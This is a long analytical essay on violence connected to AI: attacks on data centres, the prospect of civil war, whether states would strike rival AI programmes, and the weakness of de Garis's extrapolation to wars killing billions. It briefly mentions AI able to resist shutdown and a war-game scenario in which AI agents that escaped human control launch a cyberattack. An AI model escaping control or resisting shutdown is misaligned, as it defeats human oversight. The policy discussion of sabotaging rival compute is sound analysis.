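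If 33% of American adults see a high risk of extinction, that is nearly 90 million people, and almost none of them has attacked anyone. The belief is therefore a very poor guide to who is dangerous. But extinction talk reaches tens of millions of people, and it could still do harm by pushing just one unstable person into violence. It also can't explain all of the violence. The dispute in Indianapolis was about pollution, water and electricity, and the European anarchists wrote mainly about surveillance, war and the environment.

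*Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, offers an explanation that covers more of these cases. When an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, or a company replaces a worker with software, the victim may be unable to find anyone who decided to cause the harm. The article calls this an "accountability gap" and argues that victims direct their anger at visible people and buildings instead. It expects violence to become more likely when people feel real harm and also believe they have no peaceful way to stop it. The article bases this theory on historical comparisons, not a statistical test. The theory suggests that telling people nothing lawful can prevent a danger is more likely to lead to violence than only warning them of it.

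### Peaceful ways to stop AI

So far, opponents have many lawful ways to act, and some of them work. Wu reports that people have packed town halls and protested against data centres from Maryland to Oklahoma. Politicians have proposed moratoriums at the town, state and federal levels, and Maine's House of Representatives voted in April to block most new data centres until November 2027. A Michigan town used its zoning rules to block a data centre, although the developers sued the town in 2025.

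Opposition to data centres in Indianapolis has been both peaceful and violent. *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (Hedrick, 2026) reports that the council's president planned to propose a pause on new data centres in July, shortly after a city commission had rejected calls for one. *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (Indianapolis Business Journal, 2026) reports that opponents are now campaigning to unseat Gibson and other councillors who supported such projects. A church coalition had warned them in April to expect a fight at the next election. The chance to vote councillors out gives opponents much less reason to turn to violence such as shooting at a councillor's house.

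These local campaigns concern buildings, and a company that loses one site can look for another. Only a national law or a treaty could stop superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill tested in the Data for Progress poll. It would ban developers from creating AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist attempts to shut it down, and it would halt other advanced AI work until a new federal body had written safety rules. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", so a law like this has little chance of passing while he can veto it.

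This gap between opinion and policy affects the risk of violence more than an even split would. A cautious majority can win elections, which gives its members a reason to be patient. If it kept winning and the laboratories kept building anyway, more people might decide that voting was useless. CSIS points to South Africa, where police shot protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the African National Congress. Members of the ANC concluded that peaceful politics was closed to them and founded an armed wing in 1961. Unlike them, American opponents of AI can still organise, protest and stand for office.

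Heavy-handed policing could make the dispute less peaceful. In Hedges's *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'*, the journalist Daniel Boguslaw discusses more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports in which American security agencies treat "anti-technology extremists" as a new threat. The behaviour they list as suspicious includes things peaceful protesters could easily do. Lubrano warns against treating lawful critics as extremists, because it would confirm what violent critics say about the state.

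### From scattered attacks to civil war

Researchers usually reserve the term "civil war" for fighting between a government and an organised armed group that causes many deaths on both sides. James Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), counted a conflict as a civil war only if it killed at least 1,000 people in total, averaged at least 100 deaths a year and killed at least 100 on each side. The attacks in Indianapolis, San Francisco and Montreal killed nobody.

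Fearon and Laitin studied the civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Among countries with similar incomes, those with more ethnic or religious diversity were no more likely to have a civil war, and measures of grievance did little to predict where wars began. Poverty, political instability, rough terrain and a large population predicted war better. Fearon and Laitin argued that angry people exist almost everywhere, but that a small band of rebels can survive and grow only where the government is too weak to find and defeat it.

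This is a serious problem for de Garis, whose account of the war depends mainly on how much the two camps hate each other. Rebels also need recruits, money, weapons, commanders and somewhere to hide. The countries where advanced AI is being built are mostly rich, and they have capable police and intelligence services. The Vulkangruppe, a secret network, has carried out sabotage in such a country for 15 years without becoming an army.

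Even a strong state can fall into civil war if its forces divide. In Spain in 1936, part of the army rebelled and part stayed loyal to the government, so both sides had trained soldiers and weapons from the beginning. Nothing comparable has happened over AI. Soldiers and police would have to care enough about AI to disobey their commanders, and believe that enough of their colleagues would do the same. A disputed election or an unlawful order seems more likely to divide them than a disagreement about superintelligence, although AI might be one of the things at stake.

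Existing extremist groups could provide some of the missing organisation. CSIS reports that white supremacists in Michigan and Texas have already combined opposition to data centres with antisemitic messages. According to the study, the threat would be more worrying if attackers began to coordinate or copy one another's methods, or if organised groups openly supported violence. It also notes that neither the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century, nor the mostly peaceful opponents of nuclear weapons produced lasting terrorist campaigns.

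If opponents of superintelligence were voted into power, they could use the police to close laboratories and would not need a rebel army. They would face little armed resistance at home, because perhaps only a few percent of the population would side with the Cosmists. The larger danger would come from laboratories in countries that had not agreed to stop, because governments would control the forces on both sides of that dispute.

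## Would a government attack another's AI programme?

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival to slow its AI research. Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest comparison, because a government that sees a rival building a bomb faces much the same choice between acting early and accepting the result.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. An attack was more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies clashed and if the target was highly autocratic. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held governments back, and governments that felt threatened enough were willing to risk both.

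That is a problem for anyone who relies on deterrence. But almost all the targets were states without nuclear weapons, so their attackers risked a conventional war at worst. The data can't show how many of these governments would have gone ahead if they had expected to lose a city.

Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code, and got the same estimate for the effect of past violence. This checked only the calculation. A different list of cases might give a different result, and deciding which secret discussions count as "serious" takes a lot of judgement.

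Most attacks on nuclear programmes came during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel had fought both countries in 1967 and 1973. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that one state will usually attack another's programme only if the two have a history of violent conflict. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it.

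Israel and Iran exchanged direct missile attacks twice in 2024, so the missing condition, recent fighting, was present when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and China last fought each other in the Korean War, which ended in 1953. On this theory they are unlikely to attack each other's AI programmes at present, but a deadly clash near Taiwan could change that within days.

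| Target | What its rivals did | Deaths | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and held back | None | No |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered an attack and held back | None from a strike on the programme | Yes |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | 11 | No |
| Iraq, 2003 | A US-led coalition invaded | More than 100,000 civilians by the end of 2011 | No |
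| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed an unfinished reactor | No confirmed figure | No |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites | More than 1,000 in Iran and about 30 in Israel | No |

The death tolls differ so much mainly because the attackers had different aims. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel wanted to destroy one building and left once it had. In 2003 the coalition wanted to remove Iraq's government, and most of the deaths came in the years of fighting that followed. The United States went to war with Iran again in 2026, and that campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was also far deadlier than the Osirak raid. A government that set out to bomb a few data centres might kill few people, as Israel did in 1981, but one that decided it could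 never trust its rival with AI might try to overthrow the rival's government, as the coalition did in 2003.

The invasion of Iraq also shows how wrong governments can be about another country's weapons programme. The Bush administration argued that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, but inspectors found afterwards that it had no active one. The attackers were wrong even though they had spent years watching a technology they understood well. An AI laboratory would be much easier to misjudge than a nuclear programme, whose factories and materials are hard to mistake for anything else.

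Several other governments came close to attacking. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid could well have led to war. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. He thought the mission would be easy but declined because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning. These decisions seem to conflict with the statistical finding that fear of condemnation makes little difference. Such fear may mainly stop governments that don't feel their survival is at stake.

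### When the target already has nuclear weapons

If America attacked China's AI programme, or China attacked America's, the victim could respond with nuclear weapons, unlike the target in nearly every row of the table. The only actual attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear facilities in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed. Iraq was already losing a war against an American-led coalition, so it had much less to lose than a government at peace.

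He also lists cases in which people considered attacking a nuclear-armed state outside a war. Some members of the American elite called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, Moscow contemplated bombing China's facilities in 1969, and Libya looked for partners to attack Dimona after the Osirak raid. None of these attacks happened, which is encouraging. But if governments in this position attacked 60% of the time, there would still be about a 6% chance that all three held back (0.4³ = 0.064). The three cases make a high rate of attack unlikely, but they are too few to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 1%.

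The American debate about attacking China's nuclear programme is the best documented. According to the National Security Archive (2001), President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the programme and sending covert paramilitary teams against it, and his aides discussed military action with senior officials from Taiwan. Other options included small nuclear weapons. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a diary entry of 21 June 1963 by Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. The entry recounts a White House meeting at which someone raised the idea of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese plants. The State Department's published record omits the passage.

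The discussion continued under President Johnson. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. American officials also asked the Soviet Union whether it would help, but it wasn't interested. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

One reason the United States held back was a State Department study that concluded a Chinese bomb would change very little. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study predicted that the United States would still face border wars and Chinese-backed revolutions, and could still deter anything worse with its own nuclear weapons. The Diplomat also reports Burr and Richelson's view that the study had an immediate impact; their *Whether to "Strangle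 the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) examines the deliberations in detail. "Prevented" is a strong word for one study's influence, though, because officials also worried about the military consequences of an attack and had failed to find a partner.

A government that expected AGI to spread slowly through the economy, as CNAS does, could reach the same conclusion about a rival's AI. It would be less sure, because nobody has the experience with AGI that officials had with nuclear weapons in 1964. After nearly two decades with those weapons, officials could ask how a few Chinese bombs would alter a balance they already understood.

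By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, and its troops were fighting Soviet forces on their shared border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing airport that September, and border talks followed. China's arsenal was tiny then compared with today's, so an attacker now would be taking a larger risk than the Soviet Union would have taken in 1969.

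Both cases suggest that planning an attack is much more common than carrying one out. An American or Chinese document about bombing data centres would therefore be weak evidence that the country meant to do it, since a cautious government would also study the option before rejecting it.

### Data centres as wartime targets

Iran damaged three Amazon data centres with drones on 1 March 2026, in response to Operation Epic Fury. Brookings reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

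Iran was already at war when it carried out the strikes, and its stated aim was to hurt the forces attacking it. It wasn't trying to keep the United States from building a more powerful AI, and stopping a cloud service in the Gulf would not have achieved that. The strikes are evidence of what happens to data centres once a war has begun, but they aren't an example of a government going to war because of what a data centre might produce.

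Iraq's attacks on Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr in the 1980s were similar. Iraq bombed the site several times as part of a campaign against Iranian industry, in a war that had started for other reasons. If AI follows the nuclear pattern, most attacks on AI facilities will also happen during wars that started for other reasons. A war over Taiwan, for example, would give both sides a reason to hit data centres they would have left alone in peacetime, and by then they would already have faced most of the political consequences of attacking.

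Building data centres abroad could further reduce the risks of attacking American AI projects. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centres there for the most advanced AI. Brookings warns that hardening such sites is costly and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. An attacker might also expect a milder response to bombing an American company's building in the Gulf than to bombing one in Texas.

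### What players do in war games

Researchers can't observe a government deciding whether to attack an AI programme, so they ask people to role-play the decision. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After AGI" simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions of 10 to 16 people, who are chosen for their careers and knowledge and do not prepare beforehand. In many sessions they play the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. They receive intelligence about a crisis, discuss it, learn of a further development and recommend what the president should do.

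*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, which is close to the situation that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. The players first learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help.

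The players disagreed about how much it would matter if China got there first. Those who thought the first mover would gain a large and lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the risk to humanity favoured an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its lead. These beliefs also affected how seriously players considered options that might make a crisis with China more dangerous.

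This matches the bargaining theory's prediction that a government's willingness to take risks will depend on how large a shift in power it expects. The designers' choice of a 12-month deadline is therefore important, because a committee that believed it had ten years would have had time for normal procedures. Predd and colleagues don't report that any group recommended bombing China, and many of the suggestions were ways to speed up American AI, such as more investment and looser energy rules.

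Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how a war could start by mistake. In four runs, players faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped human control, and they learned only in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. A real committee might have to act before it knew who was responsible, and could retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

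In one run of another AI war game, players went further, using conventional missiles to destroy data centres that held much of the world's computing capacity. But players face no real consequences for ordering a strike. None of them has family in the target city or has to defend the decision to voters or generals. Some try something reckless to see what will happen, while others are more cautious than they would be in office because colleagues are watching.

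The samples are also small. Six runs with up to 16 people each could involve up to 96 players, but the members of a group influence one another, so there are only six discussions to compare. The players in Two Moonshots acted as Americans, so the scenario's author determined the Chinese side of the decision. Smith and colleagues say they need more runs before they can identify trends.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that war games are valuable as much for showing how and why players decide as for what they choose. By that standard, the RAND exercises are useful because they show that well-informed people given the same facts can disagree about whether an AGI lead would be decisive, and that this disagreement shapes much of what else they decide. The exercises can't be used to estimate how likely a president would be to order an attack.

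### What the game-theory papers assume

Two RAND papers use mathematical models instead of human players. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of development, without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to get AGI first, and it receives A points while the other receives B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both also lose c points, which represent dangers such as accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

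If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The better chance of winning is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 points. If c is 10, each country gains by accelerating, so both do. Their chances of winning are still even, but each is 10 points worse off than if both had gone slowly, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title.

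If c is 30, each country prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. But once one country accelerates, both lose 30 points whether or not the other follows. Keeping to the normal pace would then only reduce the other country's chance of winning. So even a government that thinks the race is too dangerous would join it if it believed its rival had already started.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the earlier case where c is 10, accelerating alone offers a net gain of 6 points when AGI arrives. If steady development earns 2 points more in every round without AGI, and each country has to stick to its choice until the end, neither has a reason to accelerate while the chance of AGI in a given round is below 25%. Above that, they race. So a peaceful arrangement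 could work for years and then break down because AGI seemed close, even if nobody had cheated.

Neither version allows a country to attack. The possibility of war is included only in c, where it makes racing less attractive, so the model can't show when a government would start one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer by letting the United States and China sabotage each other. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in Root's basic model each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or the chance to strike first makes the situation less stable, while adding shared dangers, such as an AI that nobody can control, could make cooperation worthwhile.

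Root's basic result supports the expectation of sabotage in MAIM, but sabotage isn't yet war, and the result depends on how much the saboteur expects to lose by it. Suppose sabotage is worth 5 points more than restraint before counting the risk of war, and carries a 5% chance of a war that would lose the saboteur 200 points. The expected loss is 10 points, so restraint is better. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is only 2 points, so sabotage is better. People who disagree about MAIM are largely disagreeing about that percentage, which the analyst has to supply as an input to the equations.

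The same is true of the size of the prize. Someone who doubts, as Fearon does, that AGI could disarm a nuclear power would make A − B small in the formula of Abraham and colleagues. Someone who expects AGI to do so would make it very large, and the formula would then predict a race.

### How much time would an attack buy?

A government willing to take the risk would still want to know how much an attack would delay its rival. The earlier estimate of roughly one to five years comes from a model whose main inputs are a forecast of how fast the world's stock of AI chips will grow, an estimate of how those chips are divided between countries and sites, and an estimate of how quickly better software will reduce the number needed. The user sets a target, such as the computing power needed to train a superintelligence, and the model calculates how much later the victim would reach it after an attack.

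In the model, China has about 14% of the world's AI computing power at the start and 9% by the time of the attack. The user can vary how much of a country's hardware the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the chip factories, and whether it keeps attacking.

Bombing only the largest data centres does little, even if it destroys 90% of a country's computing power, because so many new chips arrive each year. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its stock doubles every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but the factories go on delivering chips as planned.

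| | Without an attack | After an attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the attack | 100 | 10 | More than three years |
| One year later | 200 | 110 | About 10 months |
| Two years later | 400 | 310 | About 4 months |

The bombed country has more computing power after one year than it had before the attack. Hitting chip factories instead produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long, and only a handful of plants make the most advanced chips. But this works best early on, before the victim has installed most of the chips it needs, which is also when the attacker has the least evidence that the rival's programme is dangerous. In the modelled scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

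The victim could recover much of the loss by giving its surviving chips to its best laboratory. Suppose that laboratory had been using 20% of the country's computing power, and the attack destroyed three-quarters of it. If the government gave the laboratory 90% of what remained, the laboratory would have 22.5% of the original total, slightly more than before the attack. In the model, some of the lighter attacks have a similar effect and could speed up the leading project.

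These results assume that the victim keeps building at full speed. Investors and insurers might refuse to back data centres once a foreign air force had started bombing them, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid instead. Similarly, France stopped helping Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid on Osirak. The model also leaves out attacks on researchers and on the wider electricity supply. It is more useful for comparing types of attack than for predicting how long a particular delay would last.

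Even so, it suggests a large operation, because the attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, some with more than one building. Israel had an easier task in 1981 and 2007, when Iraq and Syria had each put the most important part of their programme in one place. China would find this especially difficult, because its forces are less able to strike far from home and its own AI companies depend on chips from the supply chain it would be bombing.

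A short delay makes a first attack less attractive to a government that understands these figures. It would risk nuclear war to gain a few years, during which its rival would be angrier, more secretive and probably under military direction. An attack makes more sense if the attacker could use those years to overtake its rival or force it into an agreement.

But if a government did attack, the short delay would give it a reason to attack again. Iraq is the clearest example. Israel destroyed Osirak in 1981, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 and again in 1993, the second time to punish Baghdad for obstructing UN inspectors. American and British forces bombed Iraq again in 1998 and invaded in 2003. Iran went through two rounds of war in less than a year. In the compute model too, the attacker gets the longest delays by destroying new data centres as fast as the victim can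 build them.

Iraq and Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Against a country that can, each attack adds to the risk of nuclear war. If every attack carried a 10% risk, the combined risk from five would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The difficulty of stopping an AI programme by force therefore makes a careful government less likely to attack, but it makes a long war more likely if one does.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

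Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026. Talks between leaders make it easier for a government to ask about a suspicious project before acting against it, much as the 1969 airport meeting helped calm the border crisis, but they don't remove the reasons to race. Abraham and colleagues argue that restraint would need a shared view of the dangers and some way for each government to verify what the other was doing.

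The disputes that followed were about access to technology. Semafor's *AI is driving geopolitical instability, officials warn* (2026) reported in July that a powerful new Chinese model that anyone could download had increased American concern about China's abilities. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked Washington to restrict the use of such models in the United States. Such a restriction would harm Chinese companies without giving Beijing much reason to fight. It also would not let either government see inside the other's laboratories.

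In 1994 an agreement of that sort replaced an attack on a nuclear programme. The United States had considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants, and William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues had been prepared to risk a war. Instead the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let inspectors watch the site. The deal collapsed after eight years, which is still longer than the compute model's estimate of the delay from bombing data centres. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

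## Do the death tolls of past wars point to billions?

The last step in the argument is that any major war of the late 21st century would kill billions. De Garis bases this on a graph of deaths in past wars. If the graph were good evidence, it would support the argument about rival states as much as his own.

### The sum behind the graph

De Garis's graph lists 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second World War and "Billions" for the artilect war. He gives no growth rate or equation for the step from the Second World War to the artilect war.

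The simplest way to supply one is to assume that the toll of major wars grows by the same percentage every year. The Second World War ended 130 years after the Napoleonic Wars, and a war in 2090 would come 145 years after that. If D is the toll of the Second World War in millions, and the Napoleonic Wars killed 1 million, the toll in 2090 in millions is

D × D^(145/130)

If D is 50, deaths grow by about 3.1% a year and reach 3.9 billion. If D is 100, they grow by about 3.6% a year and reach 17 billion, which is more than the roughly 10 billion people the United Nations expects to be alive by then.

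Most of this growth comes from assuming that the toll rises by a constant percentage each year. If it rose by the same number of deaths each year instead, a war in 2090 would kill 105 to 210 million people. The First World War fits the percentage assumption better, because a straight line would have put its toll at 40 million or more. But one war in the middle of the graph is weak evidence for a forecast that extends 145 years past the graph's end.

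The starting figure is also doubtful. Estimates for the Napoleonic Wars that include civilians and disease usually run from about 3 to 7 million. Starting from 5 million lowers the growth rate to 1.8–2.3% a year and the projection for 2090 to between 650 million and 2.8 billion deaths. De Garis's 1 million may count only soldiers who died in battle, but his figure for the Second World War includes tens of millions of civilians. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset uses a count of 16.6 million battle deaths for that war. Extending the growth from 1 million to 16.6 million gives about 380 million battle deaths in 2090.

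### Deaths in a century and deaths in a war

In his 2001 essay, de Garis also extrapolated to "billions" from the number of people who died for political reasons in the 20th century, which he put at about 200 million. In his 2008 paper, he put that number at about 300 million.

Scholars' totals vary almost as much, mainly because they include different things. The political scientist R. J. Rummel's final total was about 262 million people killed by governments outside battle, including through deliberate famine. *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts in the 20th Century* (2006), by Milton Leitenberg, counts about 231 million deaths from war and from political decisions, such as those behind the Soviet and Chinese famines. Matthew White, who compiles death tolls on his website Necrometrics, got about 203 million for war, tyranny and man-made famine. Adding battle deaths to Rummel's total gives about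 300 million, so both of de Garis's figures have some support.

Each figure, though, combines deaths from hundreds of events over 100 years, so neither is the toll of a single war. Some of those events happened in peacetime, such as the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people. Showing a trend would also require a comparable total for the 19th century, and the older records are too poor to provide one. *Organized violence as a never-ending story?* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as admitting that "we will never really know which was the worst century".

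### Adding the wars that de Garis left out

The graph's largest omission is the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that ended in 1864. The MIT Press Reader's *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History* lists it directly after the Napoleonic Wars among transformational wars. The rebellion probably killed tens of millions of people, although only about 100,000 died in battle, according to *After the Hemoclysm* by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel. If it killed 20 million, the toll of the largest wars did not grow between its end and the end of the First World War, 54 years later.

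The table shows how much the forecast changes depending on the wars and method chosen. In every row except the second, the death toll grows by a constant percentage.

| How the line is drawn | Deaths in a major war in 2090 |
|---|---|
| De Garis's figures | 3.9 to 17 billion |
| De Garis's figures, with the same number of deaths added each year | 105 to 210 million |
| 5 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars | 650 million to 2.8 billion |
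| Battle deaths only | About 380 million |
| From the Taiping Rebellion to the Second World War | 260 million to 1.8 billion |
| From the First World War to the Second | 7 to 570 billion |
| 5 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, as a share of world population | 1.1 to 4.8 billion |

A method that can give 105 million or 570 billion is useless for prediction.

Population growth alone does not explain the rising tolls, as the last row shows. About a billion people were alive in 1815, so 5 million deaths was 0.5% of humanity, while the Second World War killed roughly 2 to 4%. Extending that trend to 2090 gives a war that kills between 11% and 48% of the world's population. Clauset warns against assuming that deaths rise in step with world population, which would imply that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier.

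Over a longer period, the trend in the share of people killed disappears. The risk analysts Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb collected estimates for conflicts since the first century in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). Of these, China's Three Kingdoms war in the third century killed the largest share of humanity.

| Conflict | Estimated deaths | World population | Share killed |
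|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, third century | 38 million | 202 million | 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion, 755–763 | 13 million | 240 million | 5% |
| First World War | 15 million | 1.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Second World War | 73 million | 2.3 billion | 3% |

A war that killed 19% of people today would kill about 1.6 billion. If the figure for the Three Kingdoms is right, people without gunpowder once killed a larger share of humanity than a gigadeath war would. But the figure is shaky and covers at least 60 years of fighting that historians have grouped under one name. Scholars long estimated the toll of the An Lushan rebellion from tax censuses, whose counts may have fallen because fewer officials were left to count people. Cirillo and Taleb think the real toll could have been a tenth of the estimate.

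The death tolls of wars since 1945 are another problem for de Garis. His figures imply that a major war in 2026 would kill between 570 million and 1.8 billion people, but no war since 1945 has killed a fifth as many as the Second World War. The Korean War, one of the deadliest, killed about 3 million, so plotting it as the next entry would turn his line downwards.

De Garis could reply that the Korean War was not a major war in his sense, but if the graph includes only wars that kill as many people as the world wars did, the line can hardly fall. Recording only each new highest roll of a die also produces rising numbers, even though the die stays the same.

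### Why a few wars do most of the killing

War deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few extreme wars account for most of the total, so averages and trends mislead. Human heights aren't distributed this way, but Clauset imagines an America where they are and the average is still 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few hundred of these Americans at random would probably conclude that they were all tiny, but adding one giant to the sample could change the average completely.

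The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, discovered this pattern in the wars between states from 1820 to 1945. He proposed two simple rules. New wars start at random, with the same probability every year, and their sizes follow a "power law", in which larger wars become rarer at a steady rate. Above some minimum size m, the probability that a war kills at least x people is

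(x ÷ m)^−(α − 1)

The exponent α sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Clauset tested both rules on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Both rules fitted well for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with an α of about 1.53. At that value, a war at least twice as large is only about 31% less likely, and one at least ten times as large is about 3.4 times rarer.

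Under these rules, the record death toll rises over time even if war never changes, because every new war is another chance to break the record. When the number of wars doubles, the typical record grows about 3.7 times (2^(1/0.53)). This is enough to produce a graph like de Garis's without weapons improving.

### Is war declining?

People have also seen hopeful trends in the same record. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of research on prediction, quotes Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was "steadily declining" and that even a hasty reader of European history could see it. The Taiping Rebellion was under way at the time, and the two world wars came later.

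Pinker, the best-known modern optimist, argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that many kinds of violence have declined. For war, his case rests mostly on the decades after 1945, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis had named the "Long Peace". The great powers fought no all-out war with one another, and the average person's risk of dying in battle fell. But Spagat and colleagues quote his view that a war killing a billion people, though even less likely than one killing 100 million, is "not astronomically unlikely".

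Clauset asked whether the Long Peace might be luck. Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began about every 2.7 years from 1914 to 1939, and about every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He simulated alternative histories in which wars began in the same years as real wars but had sizes drawn at random from the whole record. A stretch at least as peaceful as 1940–2003 appeared in 62% of them, and one at least as violent as 1914–1939 in 11%. So the calm after 1945 could easily have happened without any change in the risk of war. The pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, according to University of Colorado Boulder (2018).

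Clauset's test rules out only a dramatic change in the risk, so the risk may still have fallen. Large wars are so rare that a real improvement would take generations to show up in this kind of test, and Clauset accepts that there is other evidence of an improvement, such as the effects of alliances and democracy.

Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar verdict from a much longer and rougher record. They gathered 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans to the war against Islamic State, and counted civilians as well as soldiers. The tail they found was so heavy that the average war would have had infinitely many deaths. This is impossible, because no war can kill more people than exist. They dealt with the limit by replacing each death toll Y, scaled to today's population, with

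L − H × ln((H − Y) ÷ (H − L))

Here H is the world's population, then 7.2 billion, L is the smallest toll they analysed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula barely changes the tolls of ordinary wars: 73 million deaths become about 73.4 million. But it turns 3.6 billion into 5 billion and 7.1 billion into nearly 31 billion, and if everyone dies, the result is infinite. They could then use the standard mathematics of extreme events and convert the answers back.

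For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people in today's terms, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, but Cirillo and Taleb estimated the true average at 36.9 million. The record understates the danger because the worst conflicts are so rare that even 2,000 years may not include a typical number of them. The finding of a very heavy tail hardly depended on any particular conflict. It held in more than 99% of 100,000 trials in which the researchers randomly deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts.

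They also measured the gaps between wars. Conflicts that killed more than 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely, so 60 or 70 years without one is weak evidence of progress. Conflicts that killed more than 50 million came about 345 years apart, but so few have happened that this average means little.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked for a date after which wars became less deadly. He found none in the wars since 1816, whether he measured deadliness by battle deaths alone or as a share of the warring countries' population. Like Clauset, he found no clear difference in the power law before and after the Second World War.

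Clauset and Braumoeller both used the Correlates of War, a standard dataset that Spagat and colleagues consider badly flawed. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China until 1884. It also leaves out the Napoleonic Wars. These gaps make the 19th century look more peaceful than it was, which hides any later decline.

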